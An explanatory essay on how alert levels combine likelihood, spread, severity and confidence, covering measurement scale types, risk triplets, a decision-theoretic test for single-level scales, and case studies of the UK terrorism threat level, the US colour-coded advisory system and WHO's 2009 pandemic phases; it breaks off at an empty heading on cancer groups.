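# Combining Likelihood, Spread and Severity in a Single Alert Level

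## What an alert level can stand for

An alert level is a category on an ordered scale that an authority publishes to prompt attention or action. Weather services, volcano observatories, health agencies and nuclear regulators all issue alert levels, as numbers, colours or words. The United States Geological Survey (USGS), for instance, uses Normal, Advisory, Watch and Warning for the volcanoes it monitors. A single level may combine how likely a harmful event is, how far it has spread, how much harm it does and how good the evidence is. Scales differ in which of these they include and how they combine them, and readers usually cannot tell this from the level alone.

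### Four quantities in one outbreak

Suppose a new fever breaks out in an inland province, and health officials in the neighbouring country have to describe it. They estimate a 10 percent probability that at least one infected traveller will cross the border within three months. This is a likelihood, the probability that a stated event happens in a stated period. Doctors have found 400 cases in 6 of the province's 20 districts. This is the spread, or how many places or people the hazard has reached. About 30 percent of patients die. This is a measure of severity, the harm that the event does, in this case to each person affected. The officials have low confidence in their account because the laboratory has tested only a quarter of the suspected cases. Confidence is the quality of the evidence behind a judgment, which is separate from the probability that the judgment states.

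Any of the four can change while the others stay the same. A new drug could reduce deaths without preventing infections, and a closed border would make an imported case less likely without helping the six districts. Confidence and likelihood are the easiest pair to confuse. Suppose two teams both estimate the likelihood at 10 percent, one from years of travel records and the other from a guess over the telephone. A minister might reasonably act on the first estimate but ask for more data before acting on the second.

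Severity can mean the harm to each patient, measured in deaths per hundred patients, or the harm of the whole outbreak, measured in total deaths. Total deaths already reflect the spread, because they depend on the number of cases as well as the share of patients who die. If 30 percent of 400 patients die, there are 120 deaths. A scale that rates both spread and total deaths therefore counts the spread twice.

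A real assessment from 2026 has much the same parts. In May the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda declared outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus disease, a type of Ebola disease, and by June 2 the two countries had 378 confirmed cases and 63 deaths. In *Assessment of Risk to the U.S. Population from the Ebola Disease Outbreak*, written for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), Richard, Routledge and colleagues (2026) rated the overall risk as low. They combined an extremely low likelihood of infection with a high "impact", which covers both the severity of the disease and the resources needed to respond to it. They reported their confidence separately, as moderate. The rating applies only to the general US population over three months. American health workers in the affected regions might face a higher likelihood, and "low" does not describe the situation in Ituri, the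 Congolese province at the centre of the outbreak.

The grid behind that rating appears in *How CFA Conducts Risk Assessments*, the methods page of CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics. It has six categories of likelihood and six of impact, and 9 of its 36 cells are rated "low". One is the Ebola cell, and another combines extremely low impact with high likelihood, meaning that most people will probably catch or encounter the infection. A mild cold that spread through most of the country would therefore get the same rating as Ebola. The methods page also includes spread in likelihood, which it defines as the "probability or extent of infection". These can differ, since a disease may be certain to arrive but reach only a dozen people. CDC lets the assessors decide which factor should dominate.

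Factors such as spread and severity can also be kept separate instead of merged. According to the World Health Organization (WHO) page *Risk assessment*, governments consider four things separately when deciding whether to notify WHO of an event: its severity, whether it is unusual or unexpected, its potential for international spread, and whether travel or trade restrictions are likely.

### What the numerals mean

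When alert levels have numbers, people tend to do arithmetic with them. Whether that arithmetic makes sense depends on the type of scale. The usual classification comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, who was responding to a British committee that had debated for seven years, without agreement, whether anyone could measure human sensation. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) defined measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. He classified scales by how far one can change the numerals without losing the information the scale carries.

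On a nominal scale, the numbers are only names, like those on football shirts, and any two can be swapped. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, gives only order, so any renumbering that preserves the order works equally well. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Only a ratio scale, such as length, weight or a count of cases, has the true zero needed for "twice as much" to hold in every unit.

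Most alert levels are ordinal, so a ministry could rename levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 1, 5, 6 and 7 without losing any information. The statement "level 4 is twice level 2" depends on the labels, since 7 is not twice 5. Averages also depend on the labels. Two provinces at levels 1 and 4 average 2.5, which looks worse than two provinces both at level 2. Under the new names the averages are 4 and 5, so the ranking reverses.

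Stevens thought a ban on averaging ordinal data would serve no good purpose, since the practice is often fruitful, but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson reject even this guidance in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objecting that users of Stevens's classification disregard both its early critics and decades of progress in data analysis. The narrower point about alert levels does not depend on that dispute. Krisper (2021) observes in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that the numbers on such scales are placeholders for class labels. Multiplying a 3 by a 2 is then the same operation as multiplying "high" by "moderate", though it looks more legitimate when written in numbers.

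Some scales fix the size of their steps. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's page *The International Nuclear Event Scale*, severity on the nuclear scale rises about tenfold with each level, so level 4 would be roughly a hundred times as severe as level 2. More often, designers start with quantities that have ratios (10 percent is twice 5 percent, and 400 cases are twice 200) and discard those ratios when they sort the quantities into levels.

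### Hazard and risk

The *Definition* from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) describes a hazard as any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Risk also depends on how probable the harm is and how bad it would be. *Understanding disaster risk*, on UNDRR's PreventionWeb site, expresses disaster risk as the likelihood of loss in a given period and says it arises when a hazard meets people and property in its path. By that account, a volcano on an uninhabited island is a considerable hazard but poses little risk.

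In practice, the terms "hazard" and "risk" overlap. UNDRR lists frequency and probability among the characteristics of a hazard, so a "hazard level" may already include the likelihood of an eruption or a flood, though not of the resulting loss. Readers have to check which probability, if any, the level includes.

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), the best-known formal treatment, distinguishes risk from hazard. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it carries a great risk in a rowboat but a small one on the liner Queen Elizabeth. The paper expresses this in a symbolic equation, risk = hazard / safeguards, which implies that more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. Kaplan and Garrick count awareness as a safeguard, since a hole in the road is less dangerous to a driver who knows about it. An alert level that people heed therefore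 lowers the risk it reports, which makes it harder to check later whether the warning was right.

Their definition starts from three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer to the first question is a scenario, s. It has a probability, p, and a consequence, x, which measures the damage. The risk is the complete set of these triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

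A hazard, in the same notation, is the set of pairs (sᵢ, xᵢ), with the probabilities left out. For the neighbouring country in the invented outbreak, the list for the next three months might look like this:

| Scenario | Probability | Deaths | Probability of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No infected traveller arrives | 0.900 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Travellers arrive and hospitals isolate them | 0.080 | 3 | 0.100 |
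| An outbreak in one city | 0.018 | 100 | 0.020 |
| A national epidemic | 0.002 | 5,000 | 0.002 |

The last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom. Plotting this column against the number of deaths gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. Since no list of scenarios is complete, they recommend adding a category, with its own probability, for everything the analysts have not thought of.

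Multiplying each probability in the table by its deaths and adding the results gives a single number, the expected loss, of about 12 deaths. A seasonal illness that is certain to kill 12 people in the same period has the same expected loss, although the two call for quite different preparations. No row of the table contains 12 deaths, and 10 of the 12 expected deaths come from an epidemic with a probability of 1 in 500. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They held that a single number is "not a big enough concept" for risk and preferred to speak of probability *and* consequence.

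The paper accepts that a risk curve can be reduced to a single figure. An analyst can assign a weight to each amount of damage and take the expected value for each option. This makes it possible to compare two curves that cross, one with more small losses and the other with more large ones, but it involves what the paper calls "a great loss of information". The paper recommends showing decision makers the curves along with the difference in cost, and asking whether the safer option is worth the money.

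They considered even a curve insufficient, because someone in the audience always asks how confident the analysts are in it. They therefore treated the frequency of each scenario as itself uncertain and drew a family of curves, so that the analyst can state, for example, 90 percent confidence that losses above a given size occur no more often than a given rate. A later formulation, in *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018), accounts for the evidence more directly. It describes risk as a triplet of consequences, a measure of uncertainty, and the background knowledge behind both, with a judgment of how strong that knowledge is. According to the glossary, none of the descriptions it lists is risk itself, and expected loss can be informative for large populations and for individual risk, but not otherwise.

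The scheme can also include spread, because damage can have more than one dimension. Kaplan and Garrick reproduce a table for a 1,000-mile train shipment of spent nuclear fuel, in which each cell gives the probability that at least a certain number of people receive at least a certain dose of radiation. The probability is about 12 in a million that 1,000 or more people receive at least the smallest dose listed, and about 1.7 in a million that at least one person receives the largest, which is a million times greater. Such a table shows likelihood, spread and severity, but using it takes patience.

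### Why institutions publish one level anyway

Few people who need a warning will read it patiently, and many have only seconds. The USGS issues a separate colour code for aviation, from green to red, because pilots and air-traffic controllers have to take in the status of many volcanoes quickly. Alert levels also have to be easy to remember. For its two highest levels on the ground, the agency borrowed Watch and Warning from the National Weather Service, whose terms emergency managers already knew. *U.S. Geological Survey's Alert-Notification System for Volcanic Activity* (2006) lists the system's aims: to make a volcano's status clear to people who are not volcanologists, to help emergency organisations choose their measures, and to prompt people at risk to find out more and act.

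A published level can also serve as a trigger for action. A hospital or an airline can write down in advance what it will do at each level, and outsiders can see whether it did so. For use inside an organisation, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* guidance recommends simple ratings partly because they bring the main risks to senior managers without swamping them in lesser ones. Saisana and Tarantola (2002), who reviewed indicators that merge many measures into one, note that a summary figure also attracts public interest and lets people compare countries and follow their progress over time. The OECD, which publishes such indicators on government, agrees that they are easier to interpret than many separate ones, but finds that users often misread them because it is unclear what they measure.

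The volcano scale has a mild form of this problem. Watch can reflect likelihood, when an eruption has become more likely, or severity, when an eruption is under way but poses limited hazards. USGS concedes that the terms alone do not give enough information to decide on specific actions, and it sends out a detailed text with every change of level.

Anyone designing or judging a scale can take the decisions in order, since later ones depend on earlier ones. The first is whether one number is enough for the people who will act on it. If it is, the designer has to name the quantity that the level measures. A pandemic phase, for example, could track either spread or severity. The designer then chooses an aggregation rule, which turns ratings on several dimensions into one level, and defines the top level so that it covers the worst events. After that, the designer has to state confidence separately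 from the level, and finally test the scale on readers to find out what they take it to mean. The same checks apply to AI developers' capability tiers, which classify models by what they can do or help someone do. An early question for those tiers is whether they describe a hazard or a risk.

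## Deciding whether one number is enough

A single alert level is enough for a decision if every situation at that level calls for the same action. For example, if every level 3 outbreak calls for a hospital to open its isolation ward, the hospital needs to know only the level. But if some level 3 outbreaks call for a vaccination campaign instead, the hospital also needs to know which kind of outbreak it faces.

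### The test and the cost of failing it

To state the test exactly, let s stand for a situation, including its likelihood, its severity and whatever else matters. Let a stand for an action, L(a, s) for the expected loss from taking that action in that situation (counting the cost of the action itself), and k for the published level. Someone who knows s picks the action with the smallest L(a, s). Someone who knows only k has to pick the action with the smallest average loss over all the situations that share the level. The cost of collapsing, C, is the extra expected loss from choosing by level alone:

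C = E[ minₐ E[L(a, s) | k] ] − E[ minₐ L(a, s) ]

The averages weight each situation by how often it occurs. C is never negative, and it is zero exactly when, for each level, a single action is best in every situation that can receive that level.

A level can pass this test and still be useless, because a hospital that would do the same thing at every level gains nothing from seeing it. The value of the level is the expected loss without any information minus the expected loss when choosing by level. Adding C to that value gives the value of full knowledge of the situation.

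Suppose a port faces one of two threats, with all amounts in millions of pounds. Threat A has a probability of 0.5 and would cost 2. Threat B has a probability of 0.001 and would cost 1,000. Both have an expected loss of 1, so a scale that multiplies likelihood by severity gives them the same level. The port can buy one of two measures, each costing 0.5. One removes the whole loss, and the other is a salvage crew that can save goods worth at most 10. The table shows the expected total cost of each choice.

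| | Do nothing | Remove the whole loss | Hire the salvage crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Threat B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.49 |

Removing the whole loss is worth the money against either threat, so the product is enough for that decision. The salvage crew averts an expected loss of 1.0 in threat A (half of 2) but only 0.01 in threat B (a thousandth of 10). The port should therefore hire the crew against A but not B, and it cannot tell from the product which threat it faces.

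If the two threats are equally common, a port that sees only the product does best to hire the crew every time, at an average cost of 0.995, barely less than the cost of never hiring it. A port that saw likelihood and severity separately would pay 0.75, so C is 0.245 per alert, about a quarter of the expected loss at stake. If 95 percent of alerts were of type A, C would fall to about 0.025. A scale can therefore merge very different situations with little loss if one of them is rare enough and mistakes in the rare case are not ruinous.

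### Why no level is best for everyone

Statisticians have studied the more general question of whether one source of information is better than another for every possible decision. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) took up a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. Under this definition, one experiment, meaning any source of observations, is more informative than another if its user can achieve every pattern of losses that the other allows, whatever actions are available.

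Blackwell showed that this definition is equivalent to a simpler one, which Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, states in terms of "garbling". Each experiment is a table, P or Q, with a row for each state of the world that lists the probability of each observation in that state. Q is a garbling of P if Q = PM, where M is a table of probabilities for turning each observation from P into an observation from Q. M must be the same in every state, so garbling adds no information. If Q is a garbling of P, then P is never worse, because anyone who has P can apply M to its observations and act as they would have acted on Q. Blackwell proved the converse, which is harder, in 1951 for two possible states. Sherman and Stein extended it to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

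A fixed rule turns each combination of ratings into one alert level, so anyone who has the ratings can work out the level. The ratings are therefore at least as good as the level for every decision. Two rival scales often can't be ranked this way. If likelihood and severity vary independently, nobody can work out a severity level from a likelihood level or the reverse, so each scale is better for some decisions.

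A designer usually has particular decisions in mind. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) distinguishes Blackwell's universal ordering of signals from an approach that fixes one decision and measures a signal's value for it. The loss from collapsing likelihood, spread and severity into one alert level is measured in the second way. Its counterpart in the general theory is Le Cam's deficiency, which, according to *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021), measures how far one experiment falls short of being as informative as another.

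Blackwell's comparison also leaves out the time and effort of reading, which matter to a pilot who has only a few seconds. If studying the ratings would cause a reader a loss greater than C, through lost time or mistakes, the reader is better off with the level.

### Conditions that favour a single axis

A single number is always available for one decision. If the choice is whether to act, the number is the expected benefit of acting minus its cost. For the salvage crew, this is the probability of the threat times the loss (capped at 10), minus 0.5. If there are several possible actions, the designer can group situations by which action is best. The designer can also check a risk matrix, the grid that assigns a level to each pair of likelihood and severity categories, by confirming that any two cells with the same level call for the same action.

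A single scale can mislead people who have different decisions to make. Suppose a national relief agency can spend 0.5 million on preparations that would avert all damage beyond the first 10 million. Those preparations are worth nothing against threat A and 0.99 million against threat B, so the agency should act on B and ignore A. The port with its salvage crew should do the opposite. Separate labels for A and B would serve both, but an ordered scale would mislead one of them whichever threat it ranked higher.

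Ordered scales work best for monotone decision problems. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes these as problems in which states and actions both have an order, and higher actions are more valuable in higher states. The paper sets out the statistician Erich Lehmann's comparison of information sources, which covers only such problems. Lehmann's comparison can rank more pairs of sources than Blackwell's because it has to hold for fewer decisions. Alert scales depend on the same restriction, since people expect a higher level to call for more precautions.

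Users with different reasons for acting can still share an ordered scale if the situations in which one should act always include those in which the next should. Suppose one port can remove the whole loss for 0.5 and another can only hire the salvage crew at the same price. Any threat that justifies hiring the crew also justifies removing the whole loss, so three levels are enough for both ports: neither acts, only the first acts, or both act. A designer can check this by listing the situations in which each user should act and seeing whether the lists can be ordered so that each contains the next.

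Users also differ in how averse they are to catastrophe. If the port has reserves of 100 million, it can absorb the loss from threat A, but threat B would bankrupt it. The port might sensibly pay 3 million to remove threat B, three times its expected loss. Paying 3 million to remove threat A would never make sense, because A cannot cost more than 2 million. The port therefore cannot decide how much to pay from the product alone, even for a measure that removes the whole loss. Giving extra weight to large losses, as Kaplan and Garrick allow, produces a single number again, but that number suits only users who accept the same weights.

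A single axis may also be enough when one quantity varies much more than the others. Suppose likelihood ranges over a factor of 1,000 and severity over a factor of 2. A measure that prevents the whole loss is worth buying when likelihood times severity exceeds its cost. Above a certain likelihood, it is worth buying even at the lowest severity, and below half that likelihood, it is not worth buying even at the highest. Severity affects the decision only between those two likelihoods, which span about a tenth of the likelihood range on a logarithmic scale. A wrong decision there also does fairly little harm, because the expected loss is close to the cost of the measure. Asteroids do not meet this condition, because both the probability of an impact and its energy vary enormously.

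An alert level based only on case counts requires severity to stay within a narrow range in future outbreaks as well as past ones. If a disease has always killed between 1 and 2 percent of patients, such a scale may work for years and then fail with the first strain that kills 30 percent. The quantity that varies most may also be irrelevant to some users. A traveller choosing between two vaccines needs to know which one works against the strain, and case counts don't show that.

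When quantities move together, one can stand in for the others. If outbreaks with more cases always have more deaths per case, ranking them by cases also ranks them by severity. The link has to be close, though, and a drug that cuts deaths but not infections would break it. Quantities can also move in opposite directions, as in the extreme case of threats A and B, where the more likely threat is always the less severe one. A port that knows the two possibilities can tell from the likelihood alone which threat it faces. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives both threats the same score, so the port can't use it to tell them apart.

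A scale can also avoid the problem of merging by openly measuring one thing and leaving readers to supply the rest. A likelihood scale would rank threat A, a flood that comes every other year, far above threat B, a disaster that would close the port. Port managers who knew how much damage each would do could account for it themselves, but others might prepare for the flood and ignore the disaster.

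### The British threat level

The United Kingdom's terrorism threat level is a scale of this kind. The government's page *Terrorism and national emergencies* describes it as the likelihood of a terrorist attack in the UK. An attack is highly unlikely at "low", possible but not likely at "moderate", likely at "substantial", highly likely at "severe", and highly likely in the near future at "critical". The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre and the Security Service (MI5) set the level. MI5's *Threat level for Northern Ireland related terrorism in Northern Ireland reduced* describes the decision on the Northern Ireland level as independent of ministers and based on factors such as capability, intent and timescale.

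The step from severe to critical adds timing rather than a higher probability. When JTAC lowered the level for international terrorism from critical to severe in September 2017, an attack was still "highly likely" by definition but no longer expected soon. The lower four levels name no period, so it is hard to say whether a year without an attack counts against "highly likely".

The scale also leaves out severity, which matters to some users. A stadium manager might respond to a likely knife attack with bag searches and to a likely vehicle attack with barriers, but both would count as an attack. Readers have to get such details from the accompanying text. On April 30, 2026, JTAC raised the level from substantial to severe after a stabbing in Golders Green, in north London. According to *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026), the decision also reflected a threat that had been rising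 for some time because of Islamist and extreme right-wing individuals and small groups based in the UK. That explanation gives a security manager some idea of what to prepare for, which the word "severe" does not. The public received much simpler advice, which was to stay "alert but not alarmed" and report anything that seems wrong.

The threat from Northern Ireland-related terrorism in Northern Ireland has its own level, which was substantial while the national level was severe. Separate levels distinguish two threats that may call for different precautions. Neither level expires automatically. The national level was still severe on September 22, when it appeared at the top of Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026).

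### The American colour code

The United States tried to put more into one level by combining likelihood, severity and confidence in a single colour. President George W. Bush established the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, with five "Threat Conditions" from green (low) to red (severe). *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (2002), which created the system, defined the risk behind each colour as including "both the probability of an attack occurring and its potential gravity". It also required officials to consider how credible and well corroborated the information was, how specific and imminent the threat was, and how grave the consequences might be.

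No formula connected the factors behind the alert level. The directive called for "qualitative assessment, not quantitative calculation". The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed officials at the Department of Homeland Security about how they chose the level. According to its report *Homeland Security* (2004), they described a flexible approach covering "all relevant factors" and called the process inherently subjective. They also considered how vulnerable the likely targets were and, when deciding to lower the level, whether protective measures had worked. A higher level was supposed to prompt those measures, so the level depended partly on the response to it.

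The system did badly on the test at the start of this section. Orange could mean a vague report of a catastrophic plot, which calls for more intelligence work, or solid evidence of a small attack on one site, which calls for guards at that site. GAO surveyed 28 federal agencies and 56 states and territories about three orange alerts in 2003 and early 2004. For the last of these alerts, 24 of 25 agencies said that knowing the timing of the threat would have helped them choose measures, and 34 of 41 states said the same about knowing which regions or sectors were under threat. One agency had put measures in place at all its facilities, whatever their location or risk. Another kept its orange measures for an extra week because nobody had told it whether Washington, D.C., was still on heightened alert.

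The cost of responding also varied between users. GAO calculated that the alerts added between about $190 and $3.7 million a day to an agency's costs, although it warned that the figures were imprecise. More than half of the agencies that replied already operated at high security whatever the colour, so they had little to add when it changed. The level was therefore of little use to them, however well it summarised the threat.

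The national level also varied little. From March 2002 to June 2004, it was yellow except for five periods of orange, so three of the five colours went unused. DHS's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) lists the country at yellow and all flights at orange on November 2, 2010. It advises the public to prepare an emergency kit, stay informed and report suspicious activity, which would have been sensible at any level.

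In 2009 a task force of former officials, mayors, governors and security specialists reviewed the system. Fran Townsend, who chaired it with William Webster, presented its conclusions in the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009). The task force concluded that the colours had worked reasonably well for governments, emergency services and companies, but poorly for the public. This fits the decision test, since many institutions had written plans for what to do at each level. The task force's executive summary, which Security Debrief reproduced, credited the system with a major contribution to national planning, but also reported indifference among the public at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst.

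The task force blamed alerts that covered too much of the country, gave too little detail and went up more easily than they came down. It recommended that alerts name the region and sector under threat, describe the type of threat and the credibility of the source, and tell people what to do. It also said that if DHS kept a graded scale, the scale should have three levels instead of five, and an alert should return to the lowest, "guarded", within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it higher. The members split evenly over whether to keep the colours.

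None of these criticisms was directly about the decision to combine probability with gravity. The British level does not name a target or expire either, so the American failure does not prove that a scale of likelihood alone works better. It is stronger evidence against using one national colour for threats that differ in place, timing and quality of evidence. But GAO acknowledged that terrorists may change their plans in response to a specific warning, and that the government may not have the details or be able to share them.

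DHS replaced the colours in April 2011 with the National Terrorism Advisory System. In the White House's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011), Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano promised alerts only when there was a specific or credible threat. Each alert would summarise the threat, explain what the government was doing and what people could do, and carry an end date. The system kept two grades, which Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* defines as "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for a credible, specific and impending one. The grades therefore reflected timing and the quality of the evidence, while the possible harm was left to the text of the alert. Grossman (2015) described the system as silent since its inception. It had avoided the constant alerts of the old system, but its warnings were still untested.

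## Naming the quantity: pandemic phases and carcinogen groups

The British threat level measures only likelihood, but its second-highest category is called "severe". Someone who hadn't read the definition might think the word described how destructive an attack would be. Two health scales have caused similar confusion, with larger consequences. WHO's influenza phases tracked how far a virus had spread, but in 2009 many people thought they showed how dangerous it was. WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) sorts substances by how strong the evidence is that they cause cancer, but readers often assume it sorts them by how much cancer they cause.

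### What the phases measured

WHO introduced its pandemic phases in 1999 and published the last revision of the six-phase version on 25 April 2009, as a new H1N1 influenza virus was spreading in Mexico and the United States. Phases 1 to 3 covered viruses that circulated in animals or infected people only sporadically. WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), a review of the H1N1 response by a committee of outside experts, describes the upper phases as follows.

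| Phase | Criterion | Estimated probability of a pandemic | Main action in affected countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A virus of animal or mixed origin passes between people well enough to sustain community-level outbreaks | Medium to high | Rapid containment |
| 5 | Two or more countries in a single WHO region have had sustained community-level outbreaks of the virus | High to certain | Carry out the national pandemic plan |
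| 6 | At least one country in another WHO region has had them too | Pandemic in progress | Same as phase 5 |

The criteria for these phases concern spread, which the third column uses to predict a pandemic. By phase 6 the pandemic is already under way, so there is nothing left to predict. None of the criteria covers how ill the virus makes people.

WHO moved to phase 5 on 29 April. By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 laboratory-confirmed cases. Two days later WHO's emergency committee unanimously advised a move to phase 6, and the director-general, Margaret Chan, announced that a pandemic had begun. She said in the same statement that it would probably be of moderate severity, at least in its early days, and that the overwhelming majority of patients had mild symptoms and recovered fully. The next day WHO (2009) quoted its director for the Western Pacific, Shin Young-soo, as explaining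 that phase 6 did not mean the disease had become more dangerous.

WHO therefore published both quantities, but only one had a number and a set of criteria. The WHO committee found that nobody had defined "mild" or "moderate", and that officials used the words both for individual patients' illness and for the pandemic as a whole. People were likely to read the number as a measure of severity. In May, according to CBS News' *Nations Urge Caution Over Flu Response*, Mexico's health minister, José Ángel Córdova, had told reporters that people did not understand the numbers: "They think that when you go to a higher level things are worse."

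### How a measure of spread became a trigger

In WHO's table, the step from phase 5 to phase 6 changed no recommended action in either affected or unaffected countries. By the decision test in the previous section, the two phases could have been merged. But some governments had signed advance contracts for pandemic vaccine that took effect when WHO declared phase 6. *The Public Health Response to 2009 H1N1* describes how the declaration, together with a recommendation from CDC, set off a race among a small number of manufacturers, some of which had agreements requiring them to switch to pandemic vaccine.

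Britain's health secretary, Alan Johnson, had warned reporters at WHO's annual meeting on 18 May that stopping production of seasonal vaccine could cause more deaths than swine flu, since seasonal influenza kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. At that point WHO knew of 76 deaths from the new virus.

Some countries also based their own responses on the global phases, and began measures before they had any cases. A single global level could hardly have suited every country. Those hit early told the WHO committee that the declarations came too late, while those hit later said they came too soon.

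National scales had similar trouble. Australia's plan had its own phases, including "contain" and "sustain". By the start of June 2009, the state of Victoria had too many cases for "contain", but the measures planned for "sustain" were out of proportion to a disease of moderate severity. According to the Australian Department of Health's *Decision making*, Victoria proposed its own phase, "modified sustain", on 2 June. Australia later added a national phase called "protect". The department's *Review of Australia's Health Sector Response to Pandemic (H1N1) 2009* (2011) presents this addition as proof of a flexible system. It is also evidence that the original phases did not fit a virus that spread widely and made most people only mildly ill.

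The planners had spent years preparing for H5N1 avian influenza, which killed about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another. If any virus that began to spread easily between people would be that lethal, measuring spread would be enough. H1N1 spread widely without being that lethal, but the plans were still based on the assumption that wide spread meant catastrophe.

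The misreading also affected the level itself. AP's *Nations urge WHO to change criteria for pandemic* reported that dozens of countries asked WHO in May to take account of how deadly the virus was, because they feared panic and economic damage. In CIDRAP News' *WHO may redefine pandemic alert phases* (2009), Keiji Fukuda, WHO's senior official for health security, answered a question about the agency's reluctance to declare phase 6 by asking what anyone would gain from it. He said the moves to phases 4 and 5 had focused attention and brought in resources, but another move without a clear change in the global situation could cause extra work, panic and cynicism. These concerns are sensible for someone issuing a warning but have no place in a measurement of spread. Once they influence the timing, an outsider can't tell whether an unchanged phase means that the virus has stopped spreading or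 that officials are worried about the reaction.

### The dispute over the word "pandemic"

From 2003, WHO's web page on pandemic preparedness described an influenza pandemic as causing epidemics worldwide "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO removed that phrase on 4 May 2009, after a question from a CNN reporter and about five weeks before it declared the pandemic. The Council of Europe later cited the edit as evidence that WHO had changed its definition so that it could declare a pandemic without showing that the disease was severe. WHO replied that the wording had only ever been a description, not a definition.

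Doshi, in *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza*, found both sides partly right. WHO could not have changed its formal definition, because in ten years of issuing guidelines it had never written one. It declared the pandemic under the definition of phase 6, which the web page did not affect. But the guidelines had changed. The 1999 version tied the declaration to signs that serious illness and death were likely in at least one segment of the population. The 2005 version listed severity among the factors that might separate phases 3, 4 and 5, and required a new subtype of virus, which the 2009 H1N1 virus was not. The 2009 version dropped both conditions.

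The WHO committee thought WHO could reasonably deny having changed the definition, but had invited suspicion by editing the page without notice. Critics had also accused WHO of rushing to declare phase 6 to enrich vaccine makers. The committee found no evidence of commercial influence and concluded that WHO had waited until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable.

The more lasting disagreement is about what "pandemic" should mean. Doshi argues that the word has to imply some severity, since otherwise pandemic plans would have no reason to be separate from those for ordinary influenza. The committee preferred to define a pandemic by spread alone and measure severity separately, because decisions depend on both. Its chairman, Fineberg (2014), repeats that view in *Pandemic Preparedness and Response*. The committee's definition makes a better scale because each quantity can change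 without affecting the other. Doshi is right, though, that people had been using the word to imply severity. A plan that is written for a catastrophe and activated by the word "pandemic" presupposes a severe outbreak, even if the definition doesn't mention severity.

The committee found the phase structure "needlessly complex", with more stages than different responses. Countries had used the phases for planning, for describing the global situation and for triggering action, and the committee recommended separating these uses. It suggested that three phases (baseline, alert and pandemic) might be enough. It also asked WHO to develop measures of severity, to define terms such as "moderate" in numbers, and to practise on every seasonal epidemic so that the measures would be ready for the next pandemic.

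### The case for measuring spread first

WHO had good reason to base its phases on spread, since officials can observe it before they know how severe a disease is. Its representatives said in the Los Angeles Times article *Officials urge WHO to change swine flu alert criteria* that severity would differ from country to country, while transmission was a clear and objective measure.

The early data on H1N1 support the first half of that claim. WHO had planned to rate severity on a three-point scale, but on 28 April it judged the information from Mexico, the United States and Canada insufficient. Hospital admissions were a poor guide to severity because Mexico and some other countries at first admitted every patient to control the spread, while countries with few beds admitted few. Among 899 patients in Mexican hospitals, 58 became critically ill, and 41 percent of those died. These figures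 were alarming, but they did not show how many people had caught the virus and stayed at home.

Even in hindsight, how severe the 2009 H1N1 pandemic was depends on what one counts. Fineberg cites estimates of between about 106,000 and 396,000 deaths worldwide, similar to a relatively mild year of seasonal influenza. But H1N1 killed an unusually large share of children and young adults, so the years of life lost exceeded those of a typical season. Anyone designing a severity scale would also have to specify which quantity it measures, such as deaths or years of life lost.

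The second half of the claim is weaker, because "sustained community-level" spread is partly a matter of judgment. By 18 May Japan had more than 130 confirmed cases, mostly among students and relatives who had not been to North America, but a WHO spokesman said the agency did not yet see sustained community spread there. A week later Fukuda said WHO was still considering what level of transmission would qualify.

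The defence justifies publishing spread early, but not letting spread alone commit a government to a response designed for a lethal virus. Countries could not have waited for good data on severity, because the first vaccine took about five months to arrive and they had to order while severity was still uncertain. Contracts could have reserved doses at phase 6 and let buyers reduce their orders as evidence came in. Several countries ended up with unused vaccine, partly because most people turned out to need one dose instead of two.

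In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four (interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition). It also encouraged countries to make their own risk assessments, according to Medical Xpress' *WHO simplifies pandemic alert system after criticism* (2013). WHO still defined a pandemic as a period of global spread, and Fineberg said in a 2014 interview, reported in CIDRAP News' *Fineberg*, that the role of severity had yet to be fully spelled out.

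WHO later developed a separate framework for severity. *Implementing the World Health Organization Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment framework*, an account of Singapore's experience, lists the framework's three indicators as how easily the virus spreads, how serious the disease is and how much strain it puts on health care.

### What the cancer groups measure

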